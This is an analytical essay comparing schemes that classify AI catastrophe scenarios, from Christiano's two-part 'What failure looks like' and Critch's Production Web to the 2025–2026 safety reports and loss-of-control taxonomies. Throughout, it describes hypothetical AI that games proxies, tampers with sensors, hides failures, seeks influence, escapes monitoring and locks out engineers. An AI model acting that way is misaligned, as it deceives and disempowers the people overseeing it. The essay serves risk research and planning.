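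People receive a flood of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. The companies' board members can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

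Critch told several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves to keep up. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces fastest. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

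If this is right, fixing one company's AI will not prevent the outcome, since a less scrupulous competitor will take that company's place. Critch thought people should both make individual systems safer and reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that the story seemed to be about ordinary misalignment, because the management software was plainly not doing what its owners wanted. Christiano agreed and asked why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would want to maximise production at all. An aligned chief executive who saw that the air was running out would presumably tell the board and try to negotiate with other companies.

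Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If each decision keeps 99.99 percent of what people value and the losses compound, practically nothing is left after a million decisions. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly consults its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that it will then make more choices the board dislikes, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining between companies rather than a failure to align one of them.

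The arithmetic assumes that the small losses accumulate and that nobody corrects them. Christiano also answered the rest of the argument. He thought preserving human values would put a company at very little disadvantage, because it could compete just as hard for resources and still let its shareholders decide how to use them in the end. Critch replied that even a small disadvantage could matter a great deal early on, when companies are racing one another.

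Clarke and Martin placed the Production Web between Christiano's 2021 story and Part II because they thought its main fault was a crude training objective. That fits Kosoy and Christiano's reading, but it leaves out most of what Critch was trying to add. A better objective would move the story up Clarke and Martin's ranking, but Critch thought the competition would remain and gradually weaken that objective.

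### Can people patch the problem?

Later in September 2021, Martin published a follow-up, with Clarke's help, on the assumptions about society behind each scenario. People may have no time to respond to a fast takeover, but they have years to respond to a slow one, so anyone describing a slow takeover has to explain why people keep using dangerous systems.

Martin compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. Countries have not used nuclear weapons in every war where they might have offered a temporary advantage, but the world kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. He thought AI would be more like nuclear weapons if the harm came quickly, had a clear precedent, and was certain in advance. Part I is more like climate change, because its harms are slow and disputed. Part II needs stronger competitive pressure to be believable, because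 people might have to carry on after seeing violent failures along the way.

Martin also introduced "hackability", which means how far people can correct AI by fixing problems as they appear. If small fixes always work, there is no catastrophe. If they never work, early accidents keep happening and may frighten people into stopping. He thought the most dangerous case was in between, where fixes work on weak systems, so people become confident and hand over more power, and then fail on strong ones.

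Martin put Part I in this intermediate range and gave Part II low hackability, because he thought it would be hard to train away the tendency to seek power. The intermediate range seems to fit Part II better. A system that behaves well while it is weak will respond to correction, or at least appear to, so people would think their fixes were working. Martin acknowledged elsewhere in the follow-up that hidden goals could produce the intermediate case if systems don't need much ability to appear aligned.

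He wrote that the AI in Part I needs effectively no ability to take over, because people keep delegating power to it until they lose control. But Christiano had told Shulman in 2019 that he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year after things went wrong. The classification kept the gentle ending that Christiano had come to consider misleading.

### From stories to research problems

*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, published in December 2021, also included the two parts. It belongs to a project that maps how the main claims about AI risk depend on one another. The project's diagram lists "Slow-rolling Catastrophe (I)" and "Correlated Automation Failure (II)" as separate ways of losing control. Both require misaligned AI, and probably an economy that depends on it. In both, no single group or coalition gains enough advantage to overpower everyone else.

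The names come from the tempo of Christiano's two endings, but the definitions are based on causes. A slow-rolling catastrophe is any failure in which AI systems irreversibly send civilisation off course by pursuing proxies, whether slowly or quickly. A correlated automation failure is any case in which influence-seeking systems collectively take power "through whatever means", even if automation does not fail and nothing happens suddenly.

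The diagram also has a third outcome, "Extreme Moloch", in which AI does what people want but competition between people destroys most of what they value. The project files the Production Web under slow-rolling catastrophe. On Critch's reading, much of it would fit better under Extreme Moloch, so its category depends on whether the companies' AI is misaligned, which is disputed. The project's members conceded that the outcomes are less distinct than their diagram suggests. They also left out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

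Around the same time, Nanda wrote a guide to alignment research organised by "threat models", which are specific stories about how AI could cause a catastrophe. He wanted these stories to help researchers choose problems to work on. His main headings were power-seeking AI, "you get what you measure", and coordination failures caused by AI. The second heading came from Part I. Part II had no heading of its own, and its closest match was inner misalignment, which Nanda treated as a special case of power-seeking. He discussed the Production Web under coordination failures.

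Nanda argued that society normally corrects bad proxies, for example by taxing pollution when companies pursue profit at everyone else's expense. He gave three reasons this might fail with AI. Governments already struggle to regulate drones and social media, and AI may develop faster. People may not understand what the systems are doing, much as it took a long time to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Once the economy depends on AI, problems may be very hard to fix. He thought it highly unclear whether this would amount to an existential risk. Other researchers disputed whether Part I should be separate from power-seeking.

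### DeepMind's grid

In November 2022 members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published a review of ten threat models, which they sorted by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

They distinguished two causes. In "specification gaming", people give bad feedback on the training data, such as when a city rewards its police AI for discouraging crime reports. In "goal misgeneralization", a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended when it meets conditions unlike those in training. For example, a city might reward its AI only for real crime prevention, but the AI starts discouraging reports after it moves to another city.

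The team also distinguished two paths, misaligned power-seeking and the interaction of multiple systems. In the second, the danger comes from complicated relations between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop using.

The team put Part I in the cell for specification gaming and interaction of multiple systems, next to the Production Web. It put Part II under power-seeking, with both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as causes. That cell also held Carlsmith's report, the team's own consensus on the most likely route to catastrophe from misaligned AI, and Ajeya Cotra's story about Alex, a model that plays along with its training. Clarke and Martin's scheme instead treats Part II as purely an inner failure.

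Some cells held only question marks because the team had found no threat model in which goal misgeneralization, alone or together with specification gaming, leads to catastrophe through the interaction of multiple systems. It thought such threat models would be interesting to see.

The cascade of failures in Part II arguably fills this gap already. In its summary of Part II, the team describes the cascade but stresses that the systems are deliberately doing things people don't want. The power-seeking label therefore fits systems that defect on purpose, but not those that fail by accident. The team admitted that it had not analysed interactions between systems much.

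The line between the two causes is also unstable. The team defines feedback as good if it rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would do, so a single mistake among an enormous number of training examples is enough for a failure to count as specification gaming, even if the mistake made no difference. The team acknowledged this drawback.

Later, an intern at EffiSciences, a French nonprofit, compiled a cheat sheet of AI risk scenarios because they thought DeepMind's account of technical causes was inadequate. For instance, DeepMind had classified a scenario by Michael Cohen and colleagues as specification gaming, but the intern thought it was closer to goal misgeneralization. In that scenario, an AI earns reward for keeping a room at the right temperature, which it learns only through a sensor, and it eventually tampers with the sensor.

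The intern has a point, because if the sensor was accurate throughout training, all the feedback may have been correct, and the AI still had to infer whether its goal was the temperature or the reading. Cohen told the DeepMind team that this part of his argument was fundamentally about how goals generalise. The same question arises for any version of Part I that ends with AI seizing the sensors, so Part I's place in the grid is less certain than it looks.

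The cheat sheet gave more weight to social causes. The intern found that competitive pressure was the most common reason people used unsafe AI in these scenarios, and concluded that humanity could solve the technical problem and still face disaster if someone didn't use the solution. But the intern also cited Part I as a disaster that could happen without any agentic AI, a reading that Christiano had already corrected. Clarke and Martin had followed his correction. The intern warned that the scenario writers had not approved the entries.

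### What the categories kept

| Scheme | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey | Easily measured goals; people lose some influence | Accidental influence-seeking; people lose all influence |
| Clarke and Martin | Slow, many systems, outer misalignment | Slow, many systems, inner misalignment |
| *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* | AI pursues proxies that diverge from what people want | AI seeks influence and collectively takes power |
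| Nanda | A threat model of its own, "you get what you measure" | No heading; closest to inner misalignment, under power-seeking |
| DeepMind | Specification gaming, through interacting systems | Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, through power-seeking |

Sorting by cause made the two parts more useful to researchers, who can study bad feedback and unintended goals in current systems but can't observe whether a catastrophe is a whimper or a bang until it happens. The two causes also call for partly different work. Better measurements may prevent specification gaming, but a system that has learned the wrong goal can pass every measurement in training, so researchers also need ways to examine what it has learned.

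It also left room for Christiano's 2021 story, which would have had no place in a scheme that paired proxies with slow decline.

But the cause of a failure doesn't determine how much time people have to respond. One of the new scenarios in Martin's follow-up is "compounding disasters", in which AI systems pursue fairly reasonable proxies but cause a series of serious accidents. For example, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can stop them. Each accident weakens society's ability to handle the next, and AI takes over in the resulting disorder. The scenario has much the same cause as Part I, but its ending is much closer to Part II's.

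Critch's stories show the same thing even more clearly. In the slow Production Web, automation spreads through the economy over several years. In his fast version, automated organisations make deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year. The organisations in both versions pursue production, so Clarke and Martin classified both under the same kind of misalignment. A government might have time to pass a law in the slow version, but probably not in the fast one.

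## How do classifications since 2024 separate slow from sudden loss of control?

The schemes of 2021 and 2022 sorted catastrophes mainly by their technical cause. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) again separated slow catastrophes from sudden ones. Other recent schemes sort by whether the AI acts against people's wishes, or by how bad the damage is and whether people can undo it. None of these schemes divides failures exactly as Christiano's Part I and Part II do.

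### Many small harms and a last push

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An AI told to make paperclips, for example, might get rid of people because they could switch it off. The philosopher Toby Ord considers an existential catastrophe to be, by its nature, a single decisive moment.

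Her "accumulative" alternative starts with harms that are not existential in themselves. They build up, worsen one another and make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

Kasirzadeh explains this using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a network affect each other. A disturbance starts in one part of the network, such as a faulty trading program, and spreads to the parts that depend on it. Feedback can then amplify it. For example, a government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance and then respond with still more surveillance. Beyond some threshold, a small further disturbance can transform the whole system.

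She illustrates the process with a story set in 2040, in a society that has lived with several problems for years. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth.

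Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them so distrustful that order is hard to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors because conditions are so unusual. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

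Whether a society survives such an attack can depend on when it happens. In an invented example, a society can at first survive a shock of up to 100 units. Each year AI-related harms lower that limit by 8 units and repairs restore 3, so it falls by 5. The society could survive a 45-unit blackout in year 11 but not in year 12. If repairs restored 6 units a year, it could survive the same blackout through year 27, and if they restored 8, it could survive it in any year. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires harms to outpace repairs for a long time, much as Part I requires AI to outpace people's patches.

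### How this differs from Part II

Part II also has a slow build-up and a sudden end, and a cyberattack could trigger that end in either story. But in Kasirzadeh's story damage builds up, whereas in Part II people become dependent on systems that work well. In her story, a hospital might cope less well with each attack as it runs short of money and public trust. In Christiano's, a hospital might treat more patients every year, using AI that its staff can no longer do without, until the AI stops cooperating.

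The warning signs would therefore differ. The accumulative path should produce many visible problems, whereas in Part II the last years before the collapse may look excellent, because the only systems left are those that wait to misbehave.

The aftermath would differ too. Kasirzadeh's story doesn't require any AI to seek influence, so survivors may have no AI opposing them, unlike those in Part II, and that should make it easier to rebuild.

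This matters for one objection she considers, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 grew from a regional health crisis into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy was growing again in 2021.

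Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and should guide monitoring, but she leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work. Without knowing those thresholds, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one that is coping.

She recommends central controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

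Part I fits the accumulative type poorly because it needs no trigger or collapse and can continue while every indicator improves. Part II involves many AI systems and a society that has already become vulnerable, so its structure is closer to the accumulative type than to the decisive one, though it adds influence-seeking. Only the stereotype that Christiano rejected is clearly decisive.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* drew a similar contrast almost five years before Kasirzadeh, who thought that nobody had yet applied the contrast to existential risks from AI. Her reference list includes Christiano only as a co-author of a 2016 paper on AI safety problems, so there is no sign that she based her types on his essay.

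### Do AI systems take control, or do people give it away?

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or that people have little incentive to oversee. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The report further divided the active form by whether somebody had designed or instructed the AI to do so.

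The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Its section on loss of control covers only the active form. A footnote describes the passive form as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society.

Part of the passive form now appears in a section on human autonomy. Some researchers cited there argue that people who lose their decision-making skills could become worse at overseeing AI. Small losses of autonomy might also accumulate across society until they cross a threshold, an idea similar to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Bengio et al. call these possibilities highly speculative.

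Part II describes active, unintended loss of control. Part I usually starts as passive loss of control. In the policing example, nobody at city hall can follow the AI's reasoning, and the crime figures are so good that officials have little reason to try. If the AI then hides its failures or obstructs a reform, the loss of control becomes active, even though the AI is still trying to improve the same figures.

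The 2026 edition also discusses Part I's cause in a section that sets aside passive loss of control, the form Part I usually takes. It lists imperfect proxies as one source of misalignment, which makes active loss of control more likely. It also describes an experiment with a mechanism very close to Part I's, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

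Passive and active loss of control can each be slow or sudden. A government at war might hand its air defences over to AI in one night, which would be a sudden, passive loss of control. An active loss would be slow if an AI weakened its own monitoring slightly at every update. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that loss-of-control scenarios unfold at different speeds. They trace the general worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about it decades before Christiano.

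### When fixing one system is not enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by the remedies they require.

| Risk area | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm that its developer doesn't want |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing it |
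| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and changing one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm |

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily provide.

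"Knowingly" is used very broadly here. It covers an AI with a learned, instinctive bias, and one that has come to believe its developers are wrong about what is harmful. The AI doesn't have to hide anything. A police AI that discourages people from reporting crimes therefore counts as misaligned if it has learned that this differs from preventing crime. Under this definition, much of Part I is misalignment, whereas DeepMind's 2022 review placed it among interactions between multiple systems.

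A police AI that can't tell crimes from reports of crimes is harder to place. It isn't knowingly doing harm, but ten years of misleading figures is more than a short series of outputs. If every city is under pressure to use such systems, the risk may be structural. Otherwise it seems to fall between the areas, which Shah and colleagues say overlap and don't cover everything.

The line between misalignment and structural risk can also move without any change in the AI systems' goals. In the earlier game, eight influence-seeking systems gain only if enough of them defect. Normally all eight must defect, so aligning any one of them prevents a collapse, and the risk is plainly misalignment. After a shock, three are enough. Aligning one system still leaves seven, so changing a single system no longer prevents the collapse, and the risk now also meets the definition of structural risk.

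Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI that does what its operators want, is a clearer case of structural risk. The Production Web is another, if Critch is right that competition would produce the same outcome even if people fixed any one company's AI.

None of the four areas is inherently slow or fast. Shah and colleagues assume for all four that AI abilities won't jump sharply without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. But they think AI could speed up research so much that people would have very little calendar time to react.

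The paper's stated reason for separating the four areas is that they need different remedies. Rohin Shah had nominated Christiano's essay in LessWrong's review, so he knew it well, but that doesn't show that the four areas come from the essay.

### How bad, and how permanent?

Officials planning for emergencies need to know how serious a loss of control would be. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions disagreed on this. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers could be read to cover a coding assistant that deletes a database against instructions, whereas the 2025 edition of Bengio's report covered only cases with no clear path to regaining control.

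The team at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that counted as loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. The team then defined three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | What happens | Approximate cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at high cost | Between the other two | 8 |
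| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | About $544 trillion | 4 |

The lower boundary is a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues set the cost of extinction by averaging the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion. This figure is an odd way to measure extinction and serves mainly to place these scenarios at the top of the scale.

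The degrees are meant to combine severity (how many people suffer and how badly) with persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario gets the same score on the two scales. The scores therefore can't represent a harm that is small each year but never stops, which is roughly how Part I begins. They list such cases as a question for future research.

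The taxonomy also excludes human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. It therefore has no clear place for a version of Part I in which people live comfortably but can no longer influence the future. Part II is easier to classify if it ends in extinction, which counts as Strict loss of control, or if people eventually recover, which counts as Bounded.

Stix and colleagues gave one story in their list both labels. In a 2023 version of the Production Web, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, humanity has to decide when and how to shut down the automated companies. If the shutdown succeeds, decades of economic disruption may follow. Stix and colleagues called this ending Bounded and put its cost at $16.7 trillion, based on the Great Depression. If humanity dies out before it can organise a defence, the loss is Strict. People living through the story couldn't tell which label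 applied until they knew whether the shutdown had worked.

Another 2026 paper, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, deals better with quiet endings. It adopts the latest definition from Bengio's report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and classifies losses by which of the two applies. The impossible category includes futures in which nobody is killed but humanity is completely and permanently marginalised, so the irreversible versions of Part I and Part II belong together, however quickly they happen. This distinction is useful for planning, but responders may learn that a loss is irreversible only after their responses have failed.

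Stix and colleagues discuss speed separately from their three degrees. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Companies and governments might reach this state gradually, by giving AI more permissions because doing so is profitable. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then cause the loss of control, either immediately or later. Stix and colleagues add that it may be hard to say when people lost control, which is also true of Part I. This is another way for a slow build-up, here of the AI's access, to end suddenly.

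Stix and colleagues think a society in this state would be highly likely to lose control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. That conclusion also assumes that the risk doesn't fall too quickly. A constant 1 percent risk each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century, but if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent. Stix and colleagues do give a reason to doubt such a steady fall, which is that every new system or use can bring new risks.

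The 130 works they reviewed include Kasirzadeh's paper and some of Christiano's technical research, but not *What failure looks like*.

### Catastrophes that fit neither part

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, also of Apollo Research, wrote that his default story of AI catastrophe had once resembled Christiano's, except that scheming AI played a bigger part much earlier. He had since come to expect something messier.

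In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn described his median scenario for a catastrophe. AI progress keeps getting faster, and many people realise how much is at stake. They make decisions under time pressure and great tension, without knowing enough. A huge number of things could then go wrong, including rogue AI, international conflict and a concentration of power. Hobbhahn also thought it plausible that AI development would go very well instead.

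Suppose an AI company suspects its newest model of sabotage and pauses it. A rival country thinks the pause is cover for a military project and hacks the company to find out. The hack damages the company's monitoring, the model escapes, and the two governments blame each other for the attacks that follow. Six weeks later they are at war. This is much faster than the decline in Part I, but there is no moment when many AI systems turn on people. Removing the rogue model might not have prevented the war, since something else could have started it in such a tense situation.

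Christiano had expected some of this confusion in Part II, but Part II depends on influence-seeking systems that benefit from the confusion. In Hobbhahn's story, it might benefit nobody.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a similar category, "hot mess", for futures that turn out very badly without a single event or cause. It covers both "none of the above" and "all of the above". The category reflects how untidy history can be, but it gives people little idea of what to prevent first.

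Other scenarios involve much simpler errors. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that researchers pay too little attention to catastrophes in which people respond to AI extremely badly. One of its examples is an accident at OpenAI in which a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

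The reward was wrong, so this was outer misalignment, the usual cause of Part I. But the reward was completely wrong as soon as the bug appeared, rather than slowly becoming a worse measure of what people wanted, and anyone who read the output could tell. A similar bug in a much more capable system might do serious harm overnight, without a long decline or a hidden goal.

The accident shows that a careless error can survive an entire training run. It is weaker evidence that such errors could cause a catastrophe, because a team would probably notice such an obvious failure before releasing the model. The risk is greater if the system can already act on the world during training.

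*Slopworld 2035* goes further and imagines AI that is less intelligent than people but still disempowers and destroys humanity, because hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism lead people to rely on it. The result is mediocrity and stagnation. Unlike the AI in Part I, which causes harm by being extremely good at reaching measurable targets, this AI does its work badly and people use it anyway. Better measurements would therefore help only if people were willing to act on them.

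### One blackout, several labels

A scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux shows how much the labels depend on the classification scheme. Stix and colleagues included it among their 12. In the scenario, American electricity companies give AI systems more and more control over the grid, but the systems pursue the wrong target. They impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. When people buy batteries, demand rises further, so the AI systems restrict battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention completely. Countries eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services deteriorate.

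| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Label for the blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Tempo and causal path | Accumulative, if they leave society too weak to survive a later shock |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whether AI undermines control | Passive while companies hand over the grid, active once AI blocks people |
| Shah and colleagues | What the AI knows, and whether one fix would be enough | Misalignment if the AI knows its developers don't want this; structural if fixing one system wouldn't help |
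| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | Bounded |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Whether people can regain control | Extremely costly |

In Christiano's terms, the blackouts start as Part I, because the systems pursue a bad target. They end more like Part II, with AI in control of something people can't live without, although none of the systems needs to have sought influence from the start.

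Some of the labels depend on facts that would be hard to establish at the time. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a line it doesn't know needs maintenance. They call this a mistake. If the AI had known, the same power cut would have been misalignment, and engineers would have to examine the AI as well as the line to tell the difference.

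The severity label rests on a rough estimate. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The total comes to about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, with a midpoint of $2.26 trillion. The blackouts are classed as Bounded because countries manage to remove the AI. If countries had failed and never recovered, the same first months would have been part of a Strict loss of control.

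An electricity company can take some precautions without settling how to classify a loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task. An AI that balances the grid doesn't need control over battery factories or the ability to lock out the engineers.
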